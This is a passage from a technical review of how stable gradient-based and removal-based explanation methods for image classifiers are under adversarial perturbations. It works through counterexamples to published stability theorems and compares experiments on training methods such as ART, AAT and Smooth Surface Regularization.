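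The same function is a counterexample to another theorem by Wang and colleagues. According to their Theorem 1, if a function has Lipschitz constant $L$, which limits how fast the score can change, then its gradient map has a Lipschitz constant of order $L$. Here $L=11$, but the gradient changes at a rate of up to 10,000. Faster ripples widen the gap without limit, since $x+\tfrac{10}{k}\sin(kx)$ has $L=11$ for every $k$, while its gradient changes at a rate of up to $10k$.

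The argument fails in the appendix proof. Wang and colleagues correctly state that two gradients of length at most $L$ differ by at most $2L$. They then divide by the distance between the two inputs to get a rate of change, and treat the result as proportional to $L$. But that distance can be arbitrarily small, so $L$ alone does not limit the rate.

Only the limit of $2L$ on the total change remains. In this example, that limit is 22 and the gradient changes by 20. Penalising large gradients lowers the limit, but it also shortens the maps, so it does not guarantee that their direction becomes more stable. Theorem 3, which motivates the paper's training method, does not depend on this step.

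The table below lists the implications. "Stable" means that the map changes little in absolute terms. For its direction to be stable too, the map's norm must not become too small. "SmoothGrad" means the expected map.

| Stable explainer | Other explainer | Is the other stable too? | Condition or counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | Integrated gradients | Under a condition | The gradient must be bounded and change slowly along the whole path; the kink that disappears before $(1,1)$ shows that stability near the input is not enough |
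| Input gradient | SmoothGrad | Under a condition | The gradient must change slowly wherever the noise reaches |
| Integrated gradients | Input gradient | No | Sine example |
| Integrated gradients | SmoothGrad | Not in general | Sine example with $\sigma=0.0001$, where the noise is too small to average out the ripples; with larger noise, SmoothGrad has its own bound |
| SmoothGrad | Input gradient | No | Sine example with $\sigma=0.01$ |
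| SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | No | The kink that disappears before $(1,1)$, with noise too small to reach it |

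## What proofs show for LIME, SHAP, Grad-CAM and attention maps

Low curvature near an image keeps the input gradient stable there, but it does not guarantee that LIME, SHAP, Grad-CAM or attention maps are stable. LIME and SHAP run the network on partly blanked copies of the image, which a bound on curvature near the original does not cover. Grad-CAM and attention maps show values from inside the network, and the network's output does not determine those values.

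### SHAP and the steepness of the function on partial inputs

Take exact Shapley values with a fixed reference input $b$. Let $x_S$ be the copy of $x$ that keeps the features in $S$ and takes the others from $b$, so that $v(S)=f(x_S)$. Call such a copy a partial input. If $x$ changes by $\delta$, the score of feature $i$ changes by

$$\sum_{S} w_S\Big\{\big[f((x+\delta)_{S\cup\{i\}})-f(x_{S\cup\{i\}})\big]-\big[f((x+\delta)_S)-f(x_S)\big]\Big\},$$

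where the $w_S$ are the usual Shapley weights, which add up to 1. Every partial input moves by at most $\|\delta\|$, because its reference values stay put. If $f$ has Lipschitz constant $L$, neither square bracket can exceed $L\|\delta\|$ in size, and therefore

$$|\varphi_i(x+\delta)-\varphi_i(x)|\ \le\ 2L\|\delta\|.$$

This bound does not depend on curvature. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) notes that removal-based explainers need a function that is not too steep, while gradient-based explainers need one whose gradient changes slowly.

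The bound also requires $L$ to hold at the partial inputs. A Shapley value gives equal weight to every order in which features can be added, so only about a tenth of the weight goes to comparisons in which at least nine tenths of the other features are present. The rest involve inputs that stability training rarely covers. Blacking out half of a uniformly mid-grey 224 × 224 colour image moves it a distance of 137, whereas an attack that changes each value by 8/255 moves it 12.

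A function can be perfectly well behaved near the data and steep at a partial input. Take

$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_1+x_2+\tfrac12\,\psi(x_2)\sin(1000x_1),$$

where $\psi$ falls smoothly from 1 to 0 as $x_2$ rises from 0.4 to 0.6. Around $(1,1)$ the function is exactly $x_1+x_2$, and its gradient is $(1,1)$. Integrated gradients from $(0,0)$ barely move either, because the ripples average out along the path. But the Shapley values use $f(x_1,0)$, where the ripples are at full height:

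$$\varphi=\big(x_1+\tfrac14\sin(1000x_1),\ \ x_2-\tfrac14\sin(1000x_1)\big).$$

Shifting $x_1$ by about 0.003 can change the Shapley values from $(1.25,0.75)$ to $(0.75,1.25)$, which reverses the order of the features. With the kink that disappears before $(1,1)$, integrated gradients jump instead, and the Shapley values stay near $(1,1)$ because the partial inputs $(y_1,0)$ and $(0,y_2)$ lie well away from the kink.

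*Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2022) states the Shapley bound in terms of probabilities. An explainer's astuteness is the probability that, for two inputs drawn from the data at most $r$ apart, its maps differ by at most $\lambda$ times the distance between the inputs. The network is probabilistically Lipschitz if its outputs for such a pair differ by at most $L$ times that distance with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Theorem 1 then gives SHAP an astuteness of at least $1-\beta$ for $\lambda=2\sqrt d\,L$, where $\beta\ge\alpha$ accounts for inputs with some features removed.

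The theorem's weak point is Khan and colleagues' claim that $\beta$ approaches $\alpha$ when inputs with a feature at exactly zero are vanishingly rare in the data. The ripple function is a counterexample. If almost all the data lie near $(1,1)$, then $\alpha$ is almost zero with $L=\sqrt2$, and the theorem would limit the Shapley values to a rate of change of 4, but in the shift above they change at an average rate of about 225. SHAP uses partial inputs for every explanation, even though they have almost no effect on $\alpha$ when they are rare in the data. The theorem is valid if $L$ also holds at the partial inputs, which Lin and colleagues ensure by assuming that it holds everywhere.

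Lin and colleagues also arrive at $2\sqrt d\,L\|\delta\|$ for the whole map. The factor $\sqrt d$ comes from adding $d$ worst cases that cannot all occur together. Let $h(S)$ be the change in $v(S)$, let $a$ be any vector of length 1, and let $\bar a_S$ be the average of its entries over $S$. Collecting the terms for each $S$ gives

$$a\cdot\Delta\varphi=h(F)\,\bar a_F+\sum_{0<|S|<d}\frac{h(S)}{\binom{d}{|S|}}\big(\bar a_S-\bar a_{F\setminus S}\big).$$

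Over all sets of size $s$, the difference between the two averages has a root mean square of at most $\sqrt{d/[(d-1)\,s\,(d-s)]}$, and these values sum to less than $\pi$. The first term adds at most $L\|\delta\|/\sqrt d$, so the whole map changes by less than $4L\|\delta\|$, however many features there are. With one feature per pixel of a 224 × 224 image, the published factor is 448 rather than 4. Even the smaller bound is hard to use on photographs, because for a network that outputs probabilities and an attack of length 12, it is informative only if $L$ is below about 0.08.

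Some versions of SHAP fill in missing features with values that are plausible given the features present. This keeps partial inputs close to real data, where training is more likely to have an effect, but it also makes the replacement values depend on $x$. In the bound of Lin and colleagues, $L$ becomes $L+2BM$, where $B$ is the largest output and $M$ limits how fast the distribution of the missing features changes with the present ones. For two standardised Gaussian features with a correlation of 0.99, $M$ is about 5, which adds about 10 to $L$ if outputs are at most 1. Neighbouring pixels are often strongly correlated, so $M$ can be large for images too.

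Limits on the weights do constrain how a network behaves on partial inputs. A network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of the largest factors by which its layers can stretch a vector, and weight decay tends to reduce these factors. The weights also bound the Hessian, so weight decay can stabilise both SHAP and gradient maps. If a training method includes weight decay, an improvement in both may come from that rather than from the part of the objective that targets an explainer.

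### LIME: the function, the sample and the patches

LIME also depends on partial inputs. The random choice of copies and, for images, the division into patches are further sources of instability.

Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, prove that the coefficients approach a fixed limit as the number of copies grows. If all copies have equal weight, the limit for patch $j$ is

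$$\mathbb E[f\mid \text{patch } j \text{ present}]-\mathbb E[f\mid \text{patch } j \text{ blank}].$$

For fixed patches, the argument for SHAP also applies to LIME, and each coefficient changes by at most $2L\|\delta\|$, with $L$ taken over the blanked copies. LIME gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, but with the default settings this makes little difference. A copy with half its patches blank still has a weight of 0.50, against 1 for the intact image. The software blanks each patch with probability one half. With 60 patches, the average in Garreau and Mardaoui's experiments on photographs, the chance that a copy has ten or fewer blank patches is less than one in ten million, so LIME's "local" model is fitted almost entirely to copies far from the original.

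The second source is the sample. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, estimate the variance of a coefficient from $N$ copies as

$$\mathrm{Var}(\varphi_i)\approx\frac{4s^2}{\bar\pi N},$$

where $s^2$ is the weighted mean squared residual of the linear fit and $\bar\pi$ the average weight. With equal weights, the typical error is $2s/\sqrt N$. For $s=0.1$ and the default 1,000 copies, this is about 0.006. If 60 patches share a total score of 1, the average score is 0.017, so the noise is more than a third of a typical score. Reducing $s$ to 0.01 would cut the noise as much as increasing the number of copies to 100,000.

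Training can reduce $s$ by making the function closer to linear where LIME samples. Suppose the copies lie within a distance $\rho$ of $x$ and the curvature is at most $M$ on the lines from $x$ to the copies. Then the output at a copy $x+h$ differs from $f(x)+g(x)\cdot h$ by at most $\tfrac12M\|h\|^2$. The term $g(x)\cdot h$ is a sum with one contribution per blank patch, so this approximation is a linear model of the kind LIME fits. LIME's least-squares fit is at least as good, so $s\le\tfrac12M\rho^2$. Low curvature therefore helps LIME, but only if it extends to copies with most of the image missing.

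A stability test can remove the sampling noise by using the same patterns of blank patches for the original and the perturbed image. If the test draws new patterns, it counts the noise as instability. Taking more copies is less reliable in theory, because the number that is sufficient in Garreau and Mardaoui's theorem contains the factor $e^{4/\nu^2}$, which is about $6\times10^{27}$ for the default setting $\nu=0.25$.

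The third source is LIME's division of the image into patches, which happens outside the network. By default, LIME uses Quickshift, an algorithm that groups pixels by colour and position. *LIMEcraft* (2021) reports that noise in an image can greatly alter the patches and therefore the areas that LIME marks as relevant. This can happen even if the network is linear. Garreau and Mardaoui show that with black as the blank colour, a linear model's score for a patch is the sum of weight times value over its pixels. If four pixels contribute 4, −3, 2 and 1, the patches {1, 2} and {3, 4} score 1 and 3. If a small change to the image shifts the patches to {1} and {2, 3, 4}, the scores become 4 and 0, and pixel 1 moves from the less important patch to the more important one. A linear function has no curvature and leaves no residuals, so there is nothing left for training to improve. The remedy is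 to keep the patches fixed, either by using a regular grid or by reusing the patches from the original image.

The choice of patches also affects the sampling noise. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) used LIME with different patches to explain how one network classified scanned documents. They repeated LIME on the same image with new random copies. The average rank correlation between runs was 0.43 for Quickshift and 0.79 for SLIC, which both group similar pixels, and 0.98 for a 4 × 4 grid. When they combined text boxes with increasingly fine grids, the correlation fell from 0.84 to 0.62. Finer patches have smaller scores on average, but the noise does not necessarily shrink with them.

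For tabular data, LIME can divide each feature into bins, which serve the same purpose as patches. Khan and colleagues note that two almost identical inputs on opposite sides of a bin boundary may then have completely different explanations, no matter how smooth the network is.

### When LIME and SmoothGrad agree

One variant of LIME avoids both patches and bins. Agarwal and colleagues define Continuous LIME, or C-LIME, which draws copies $a$ from a normal distribution around $x$ with covariance $\sigma^2I$ and fits an ordinary linear regression to $f(a)$. They prove that its expected coefficients equal the expected SmoothGrad map with the same noise:

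$$\mathbb E[\nabla f(a)]=\frac{\mathrm{cov}(a,f(a))}{\sigma^2}.$$

The right-hand side is the standard formula for regression coefficients. For one feature, the equality follows from integration by parts. If $p$ is the density of $a$, then $\int f'p=-\int fp'$ and $-p'(a)=p(a)(a-x)/\sigma^2$.

C-LIME thus has SmoothGrad's partial stability on any network, and any stability that training adds to the expected SmoothGrad map is also added to C-LIME. These results hold only if the features are continuous, both methods use the same normally distributed noise, and the regression is unweighted and has no penalty. Ordinary image LIME, which switches whole patches on and off, meets none of these conditions.

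The function must also have no jumps, although Agarwal and colleagues state the theorem for any function. The lemma they cite requires only that the function have a derivative almost everywhere, which is too weak a condition. For a step from 0 to 1 at $x$, every computed gradient is zero, so SmoothGrad is zero too, but the regression has a slope of about $0.4/\sigma$. The earlier masking example has the same problem because its score rises in steps.

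Standard networks are continuous, but they can contain very steep ramps. SmoothGrad and C-LIME are then still equal in expectation, but they can differ with a finite number of samples. If ramps occupy a thousandth of the region from which SmoothGrad draws, 50 noisy copies miss all of them 95% of the time. SmoothGrad then shows only the gentle slope between ramps, while C-LIME responds to the rise across them. C-LIME also has sampling noise, and the number of samples its guarantee requires grows roughly in proportion to the number of features, whereas SmoothGrad's grows only with the logarithm. In tests on small networks, the two explainers nearly agreed after about 100 copies, but the inputs had only 2 to 15 features, far fewer than images have.

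Image LIME has a looser connection to integrated gradients. For a linear function, its coefficient for a patch equals the sum of integrated gradients over that patch, if the reference input is the fully blanked image. Garreau and Mardaoui tested how well this holds for real networks by measuring the overlap between the two methods' top five patches, which is the number of patches in both lists divided by the number in either. The overlap was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer on CIFAR-10 and 0.71 for one with 12 layers. On larger photographs it was 0.43 for MobileNetV2 and 0.35 for the deeper InceptionV3, against about 0.05 for random patches. Training for stable integrated gradients may therefore affect LIME on nearly linear networks, but the link is weak for the deep networks that people usually want to explain.

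### Grad-CAM can change while the output function stays the same

Two networks that compute the same function have the same input gradients, Shapley values and LIME limits. Their Grad-CAM maps can still differ, because Grad-CAM uses the activations of a late layer and the derivatives of the output with respect to them. The input gradient is the product of these derivatives and the derivatives of that layer with respect to the input, so a bound on the input gradient does not bound either factor.

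Consider a network with one feature map of two cells and an output $f=A_1+A_2$. Both derivatives are 1, so the Grad-CAM map is simply $(A_1,A_2)$. Near $x=1$, let

$$A_1=\tfrac x2+0.4\sin(1000x),\qquad A_2=\tfrac x2-0.4\sin(1000x).$$

The ripples cancel in the output, $f(x)=x$, which has a constant gradient of 1. But a shift of about 0.003 can change the Grad-CAM map from $(0.9,0.1)$ to $(0.1,0.9)$. A training objective that uses only the output and its input gradients cannot penalise this change, because the ripples affect neither.

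In common architectures, too, a Grad-CAM map can change while the class score stays stable. Many convolutional networks average each final feature map over its $Z$ cells and apply a linear layer with weights $c_k$. Grad-CAM's weights are then the constants $c_k/Z$. Before Grad-CAM discards negative values, the cells of its map add up to the class score minus a constant. A stable score therefore limits how much this total can change, but not how it is spread over the image, which is what a user sees.

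A bound on the late layer itself would suffice. If the activations have a Lipschitz constant $L_A$ with respect to the input and the weights $w$ are constant, an input perturbation $\delta$ changes the map by at most $\|w\|L_A\|\delta\|$. Weight decay can reduce $L_A$. Training on input gradients may also reduce it if the network has no easier way to meet the objective, but this has to be tested empirically. If further nonlinear layers follow, $w$ also varies with the input and needs its own bound.

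### Attention and the entropy of the softmax

Attention maps can also change without changing the output. At each position, a transformer gives the $T$ tokens (the pieces of its input) attention weights that sum to one, then uses these weights to average the tokens' value vectors. If two tokens have the same value vector, shifting attention from one to the other doesn't affect the output.

Mehrpanah and colleagues relate the stability of attention to its entropy. The softmax turns raw scores into positive shares $a_1,\dots,a_T$ that sum to 1. Their entropy, $-\sum_j a_j\log a_j$, ranges from 0, when one token has all the attention, to $\log T$, when all tokens have equal shares. Let $\mathrm{Ent}_{\min}$ be the lowest entropy the layer can reach. Proposition 2 states that the largest distance between the attention before and after an attack, $\|A_{\text{attack}}-A_{\text{init}}\|$, decreases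 as $\mathrm{Ent}_{\min}$ rises.

The proof compares the sets of attention distributions allowed by different entropy minimums. A higher minimum rules out the most concentrated distributions, so the two most distant distributions that remain are closer together. With two tokens and a minimum of 0, attention can go from $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$, a distance of 1.41. With a minimum of 0.5, the extremes are about $(0.8,0.2)$ and $(0.2,0.8)$, a distance of 0.85. At the maximum entropy of 0.69, only $(0.5,0.5)$ is possible, so attention cannot change.

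This reasoning assumes a fixed number of tokens and attention that sums to 1. It does not limit the size of the perturbation or account for which distributions a small change to the image can produce, so it gives only an upper bound on the change. A layer that always attends to the same single token has zero entropy and perfectly stable maps. When one token's share of attention is close to 1, the softmax responds very little to small changes in its raw scores. Low entropy can make maps unstable when the weights are also large enough for a small perturbation to change the raw scores a lot.

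High entropy doesn't guarantee a low sensitivity R either, because the proposition uses plain distance, whereas R first scales each map to length 1. Suppose one of 197 tokens, the number in a standard vision transformer, receives 5.5% of the attention and the others 0.48% each. The entropy is 5.20, close to the maximum of 5.28. If the peak moves to another token, the plain distance between the two maps is only 0.07, but R without its prediction term is about 0.82.

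Mehrpanah and colleagues connect the proposition to training using a 2023 result by Zhai and colleagues, which shows that the minimum entropy falls roughly exponentially as the weights that produce the raw scores grow. Those weights grew with the learning rate in their experiments, so the high learning rates that favour stable gradient maps can also raise the ceiling on changes in attention. Mehrpanah and colleagues conclude that gains in gradient stability often do not transfer to softmax attention. The proof supports a weaker conclusion, that lower curvature gives no guarantee for attention and that a higher ceiling allows larger changes but does not cause them. Replacing the softmax with attention whose shares need not sum to 1 removes this particular ceiling but does not by itself make the maps stable.

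## Experiments that train for one explainer and attack another

The theorems leave both outcomes open, so experiments have to show whether stability transfers on real networks. They follow one of two designs. In a fresh attack, the experimenter runs a new search on each network being compared for the small image change that most alters the held-out explainer's map. In a reused attack, the experimenter searches against only one explainer, then computes the other explainers' maps for the same altered image.

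A fresh attack is the harder test and provides most of the evidence on trained networks. Its scores are still only upper limits on stability, because the search may miss the worst change.

### ART under fresh attacks

ART trains the input gradient to resemble the image, so integrated gradients and GradSHAP are held-out explainers. Singh and colleagues attacked all three explainers on CIFAR-10 and compared ART with an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one. The table gives the average similarity between the maps before and after the attack, with Kendall's tau multiplied by 100.

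| Explainer under attack | Measure | Ordinary | Adversarial training | ART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | top-$k$ | 40.25 | 69.00 | 92.90 |
| | tau | 49.17 | 72.27 | 91.76 |
| Input gradient (target) | top-$k$ | 13.72 | 54.80 | 76.07 |
| | tau | 9.50 | 54.06 | 70.31 |
| GradSHAP | top-$k$ | 4.50 | 45.05 | 48.31 |
| | tau | 16.52 | 59.80 | 62.35 |

With ART, both held-out explainers scored more than 40 points higher on each measure than they did with the ordinary network. But adversarial training, which uses no explainer, also produced much of this gain. On top-$k$ intersection, it produced 55% of ART's gain for integrated gradients, 66% for the input gradient and 93% for GradSHAP. ART scored higher than adversarial training by 24 points for integrated gradients, 21 for the input gradient and only 3 for GradSHAP.

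This subtraction is rough because ART isn't simply adversarial training with an extra term. ART also trains on perturbed images, but they aren't chosen to raise the classification loss. When its predictions are attacked, the resulting network is 37.58% accurate, compared with 44.07% for the adversarially trained network.

It is unclear why GradSHAP benefits so little from the extra term. One possible reason is that it evaluates the gradient at blends of the image with other images, which ART's training does not include. Integrated gradients with a black reference instead uses dimmed copies of the image. A dimmed copy points in the same direction as the original, and ART's cosine measure depends only on direction. Sampling noise may also contribute. If the two maps use different random draws, they differ even without an attack, which lowers the score on every network.

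All three explainers use input gradients, so the experiment says nothing about LIME, KernelSHAP or Grad-CAM.

Singh and colleagues repeated the test on three more datasets, using only integrated gradients: house numbers (SVHN), German traffic signs (GTSRB) and flowers. Each cell below gives top-$k$ intersection, then tau.

| Dataset | Ordinary | Adversarial training | ART |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 40.25 / 49.17 | 69.00 / 72.27 | 92.90 / 91.76 |
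| SVHN | 60.43 / 56.50 | 39.67 / 55.56 | 61.37 / 72.60 |
| GTSRB | 68.74 / 76.48 | 86.13 / 88.42 | 91.96 / 89.34 |
| Flower | 38.22 / 56.43 | 80.84 / 84.14 | 79.84 / 84.87 |

The results vary a lot across datasets. On SVHN, ART raised tau by 16 points but top-$k$ intersection by less than one point, and adversarial training made the top pixels considerably less stable. On Flower, ART and adversarial training performed about equally well. Singh and colleagues attacked the input gradient and GradSHAP only on CIFAR-10, where ART gained most over both alternatives, so the transfer to GradSHAP could well be weaker on other datasets.

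A further experiment suggests that these scores are too high. The attacks above can change a map in any way, but Singh and colleagues also ran a targeted attack on integrated gradients, which tries to make one image's map resemble another's. Under this attack, the top-$k$ intersection was 70.64 for the ART network and 31.81 for the adversarially trained one, compared with 92.90 and 69.00 in the table. If both kinds of attack had the same limit on pixel changes, the untargeted attack should have done at least as much damage, because it didn't have to produce a particular map. In that case, it missed much larger changes. ART scored higher under both attacks, but the absolute level of stability is uncertain.

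### Finding birds with the maps

Singh and colleagues also tested whether the maps highlight the right place, which is a measure of map quality rather than stability. They used 5,794 photographs of birds, smoothed each map slightly and drew a box around its bright region. The box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least half of the total area the two boxes covered.

With a ResNet-50 network, boxes from gradient maps were correct for 50.2% of images after ordinary training, 66.73% after adversarial training and 82.65% after ART. For class activation maps, the predecessor of Grad-CAM that computes a weighted sum of the last layer's feature maps, the figures were 60.37%, 55.24% and 58.87%. On this network, ART therefore gave much better boxes than ordinary training for the target explainer, but slightly worse ones for an explainer that uses a late layer.

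The loss doesn't appear on every architecture. With a VGG network, ART raised the share of correct boxes from 72.54% to 76.50% for gradient maps and from 48.75% to 52.88% for class activation maps. Both gains are about four percentage points, and the gradient maps had much less room to improve than on ResNet-50.

ART's loss probably explains part of the large ResNet-50 gain, since a gradient that looks like a photograph of a bird is a good guide to where the bird is. But it doesn't explain everything. A similar test on 849 flower images required both marking the flower's outline and classifying it correctly. The success rate rose more with integrated gradients, the held-out explainer (from 0.337 to 0.604), than with gradient maps, the training target (from 0.244 to 0.317).

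### Networks trained for integrated gradients

There is less evidence in the opposite direction, because papers that train for integrated gradients have mostly attacked integrated gradients. Chen and colleagues tested no held-out explainer in their main text. They chose integrated gradients partly because it had been more robust than the alternatives under earlier attacks, and they named other attribution methods as future work.

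Sarkar, Sarkar and Balasubramanian (2020), in *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness*, also tested no other explainers. Their method adds two terms to the loss. The first pushes the integrated gradients of the correct class to concentrate on a few pixels and those of the strongest wrong class to spread evenly over the image. The second penalises changes in attribution, with more weight on pixels that had high attribution to begin with. Top-$k$ intersection was 81.00% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 69.50% on Flower, compared with 72.45% and 66.33% for Chen and colleagues' method.

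The term that concentrates the map gives a few pixels much higher attributions than the rest, so a small change is less likely to push them out of the top $k$. This improves the score for integrated gradients, but the objective doesn't require the plain gradient to have the same gap between its top pixels and the others, which is a reason to test another explainer.

Sarkar and colleagues also show how much the architecture matters. On Flower, adversarial training reaches a top-$k$ intersection of 55.87% on their smaller residual network and 80.84% on the much larger one that Singh and colleagues used. The gap for ordinary training is even larger. It is therefore hard to compare two training methods unless they were tested on the same architecture. Singh and colleagues' tables compare ART on the large network with Chen and colleagues' figures from the small one.

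Ivankay and colleagues attacked a second explainer. Their method, adversarial attributional training (AAT), penalises low correlation between the integrated gradients of an image and those of a perturbed copy, using a black reference image for both. It computes the classification loss on the unperturbed image, so any transfer is unlikely to come from adversarial training on predictions.

They trained networks on MNIST using seven weight initialization schemes and attacked the absolute value of the input gradient. The scores below are averages over the seven schemes.

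| Input gradient under attack | Ordinary | Adversarial training | AAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-50 intersection | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Lowest and highest top-50 intersection | 0.09 to 0.27 | 0.11 to 0.40 | 0.30 to 0.39 |

AAT beat ordinary training from all seven starting points on both measures. An attack on predictions still reduced the AAT networks' accuracy to between 4% and 9%, compared with 89% or more for the adversarially trained networks. The penalty on integrated gradients therefore made the gradient more stable even though the networks' predictions remained easy to change. This is probably the cleanest evidence that training for one gradient-based explainer helps another.

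In the main MNIST experiment, the stability gains from AAT transferred only partly to the input gradient. AAT raised the top-50 intersection for integrated gradients from 0.43 to 0.76 and tau from 0.10 to 0.72. The gains for the input gradient were a little over half as large in top-50 intersection and about a fifth as large in tau.

The spread across starting points makes the other experiments harder to interpret. Two adversarially trained networks with the same architecture, data and accuracy had top-50 intersections of 0.11 and 0.40. Researchers who train one network per method could easily mistake such a difference for an effect of the method. The measured score also depended on how the attacker smoothed the ReLU units. With extreme settings, the second derivatives vanished and the attack failed to find good perturbations, so an unstable map could appear stable.

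In the test described earlier, Wang and Kong also found that the stability trained by Chen and colleagues' method transferred to the input gradient. Fine, steep ripples can make the gradient unstable while integrated gradients stay stable, but training evidently left too few of them to cancel the gain.

Some work changes what training protects rather than which explainer it uses. *Robust Ranking Explanations* (2023) trains for "explanation ranking thickness", which measures how securely the top features stay ahead of the rest, and finds it a strong indicator of their stability on seven datasets of images, graphs and tabular vectors. The related *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) replaces adversarial training with bounds on the same quantity that require less computation, but reports that the method does not consistently beat its competitors.

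### Training the gradient's direction

*Towards More Robust Interpretation via Local Gradient Alignment* (Joo, Jeong and colleagues, 2023) returns to the input gradient as the training target. It penalises both the angle and the distance between the gradient at an image and that at a randomly perturbed copy. Training doesn't run an attack at each step, so it needs little enough compute to be used on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes.

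Joo and colleagues' held-out explainers include input × gradient and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Input × gradient is barely a separate test, since a small perturbation hardly changes the pixel values, and changes in the map come mostly from the gradient. LRP differs more from the gradient. It passes the class score back through the network, dividing each unit's share among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. Their version counts only positive contributions in the hidden layers, so the result isn't the gradient of the score.

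To measure damage, they start with a black image, restore the original pixels in order of attribution score and average the network's probability for the correct class along the way. A good map puts the important pixels first and gives a high average. They then repeat the procedure using the order from an attacked image's map, which the attack has pushed towards the shape of a picture frame. The table shows by how many percentage points the attack reduced this average on ResNet-18 networks.

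| Points lost to the attack | Input gradient (target) | Input × gradient | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 9.1 | 8.1 | 4.7 |
| CIFAR-10, trained | 4.5 | 3.4 | 1.1 |
| ImageNet-100, ordinary | 10.0 | 10.6 | 14.8 |
| ImageNet-100, trained | 8.2 | 7.9 | 7.6 |

The loss fell for every explainer, and on ImageNet-100 it fell most for LRP. Accuracy dropped by one point on each dataset. The measure is indirect because it also depends on how the network responds to partly black images, and training may change that response. The result is still evidence of transfer to an explainer that does not use the plain gradient.

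The angle penalty seems to matter less for LRP than for the gradient. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with only the distance penalty lost 6.0 points for the input gradient, compared with 4.5 for the full method. For LRP, it lost 0.8, slightly less than the full method's 1.1. Joo and colleagues also trained a small three-layer network with ART, which reduced the drop under attack from 6.4 to 3.9 points for the gradient and from 8.2 to 4.0 for LRP. ART's effect therefore also extends beyond the gradient it targets, at least to LRP.

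Testing with random noise alone would have made LRP look more robust than it was. On the ordinary ImageNet-100 network, LRP maps kept a cosine similarity of 0.948 under random noise, against 0.790 for gradient maps, yet the attack degraded LRP maps the most.

Joo and colleagues also describe a failure that stability scores don't measure. When they weighted the angle penalty too heavily, the gradient map sometimes highlighted edges regardless of the image. The map stayed very similar under random noise but did poorly on the pixel-restoring test.

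The table below lists the held-out tests in the papers named in the last two parts of this section. Arrows point from the ordinary network's result to the trained network's.

| Paper | Target explainer | Held-out explainers tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Integrated gradients | None in the main text | – |
| Sarkar and colleagues | Integrated gradients | None | – |
| Ivankay and colleagues | Integrated gradients | Input gradient | Top-50 intersection 0.18 → 0.36, tau 0.13 → 0.25 (MNIST) |
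| Joo and colleagues | Input gradient | Input × gradient, LRP | Points lost to attack 8.1 → 3.4 and 4.7 → 1.1 (CIFAR-10) |

### Smooth Surface Regularization

Wang and colleagues tried to stabilise all gradient-based explainers at once by penalising curvature. Their method, Smooth Surface Regularization, adds the largest eigenvalue of an approximate input Hessian of the training loss to the objective:

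$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\big[\ell(x,y;\theta)+\beta s\,\max_i\xi_i\big],\qquad \tilde H=W\big(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top\big)W^\top .$$

The columns of $W$ are the input gradients of the class scores, $p$ is the vector of class probabilities, $\xi_i$ are the eigenvalues of $\tilde H$, and $\beta$ and $s$ set the strength of the penalty. For a CIFAR-10 image, $\tilde H$ has 3,072 rows and columns, but its nonzero eigenvalues are those of a 10 × 10 matrix. Training needs no inner attack, and an epoch took 0.18 hours, compared with 0.44 hours for Chen and colleagues' method.

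With two classes, the penalty can be written out. If $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the gradients of the two class scores and $p$ is now the probability of the first class, the largest eigenvalue is

$$p(1-p)\,\|g_1-g_2\|^2 .$$

Training can lower this penalty by shrinking the gradients or by making the network more confident. Raising $p$ from 0.5 to 0.99 cuts the penalty by a factor of 25 with the gradients unchanged. Neither change makes the gradient's direction more stable. Joo and colleagues raise a similar objection to Hessian penalties in general, because rescaling the last layer can lower them without changing the normalised map.

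Despite this, the method had some effect. Wang and colleagues ran new attacks on 500 CIFAR-10 images, with limits of 2, 4, 8 and 16 on a pixel scale from 0 to 255. They report the area under the curve over these limits on a logarithmic scale, and dividing it by the width of that scale gives an average. The attack targeted the top features and used gradient and SmoothGrad maps multiplied by the input. The average shares of the top 20 features that survived were as follows.

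| Training | Input gradient | Integrated gradients | SmoothGrad | Training accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.25 | – |
| Smooth Surface Regularization | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 81.2% |
| Adversarial training | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 82.9% |
| Chen and colleagues' method | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 49.5% |

Smooth Surface Regularization improved the stability of integrated gradients and SmoothGrad at least as much as that of the input gradient, but all the gains were small. SmoothGrad gained 0.10 compared with SmoothGrad on the ordinary network, so the stability that averaging provides on any network cannot explain the gain.

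The network in the last row has by far the most stable maps, including those of two explainers that were not the target. This is not strong evidence for transfer, because the network classified only half of its training images correctly, and a network that has learned little may have stable maps because it computes a simpler function. Wang and colleagues found the method sensitive to the initial weights and slow to converge, and this network was their best attempt.

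The adversarial training row is also a poor guide, because Wang and colleagues trained that network against perturbations far smaller than those in the test. The training perturbations had a length of 0.25 on the scale from 0 to 255, while the smallest attack, which moves each of the 3,072 values by 2, has a length of 111. They note that adversarial training did much better when they rescaled the data. On ImageNet, they attacked a publicly released, adversarially trained ResNet-50. The share of the top 1,000 pixels that survived the attack was 0.74 for the input gradient, 0.85 for integrated gradients and 0.77 for SmoothGrad, compared with 0.24, 0.35 and 0.46 on an ordinary ResNet-50.

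### Reusing one explainer's attack

Wang and colleagues also tested whether an attack on the input gradient damages other maps. If it does, an attacker can save computation, since one gradient takes much less computation than the 50 that integrated gradients or SmoothGrad needed in their experiments. They perturbed each of 200 ImageNet images to change its gradient map on an ordinary ResNet-50, then computed integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and Uniform Gradient for the same perturbed images. Uniform Gradient is their variant of SmoothGrad, with noise drawn uniformly from a fixed range.

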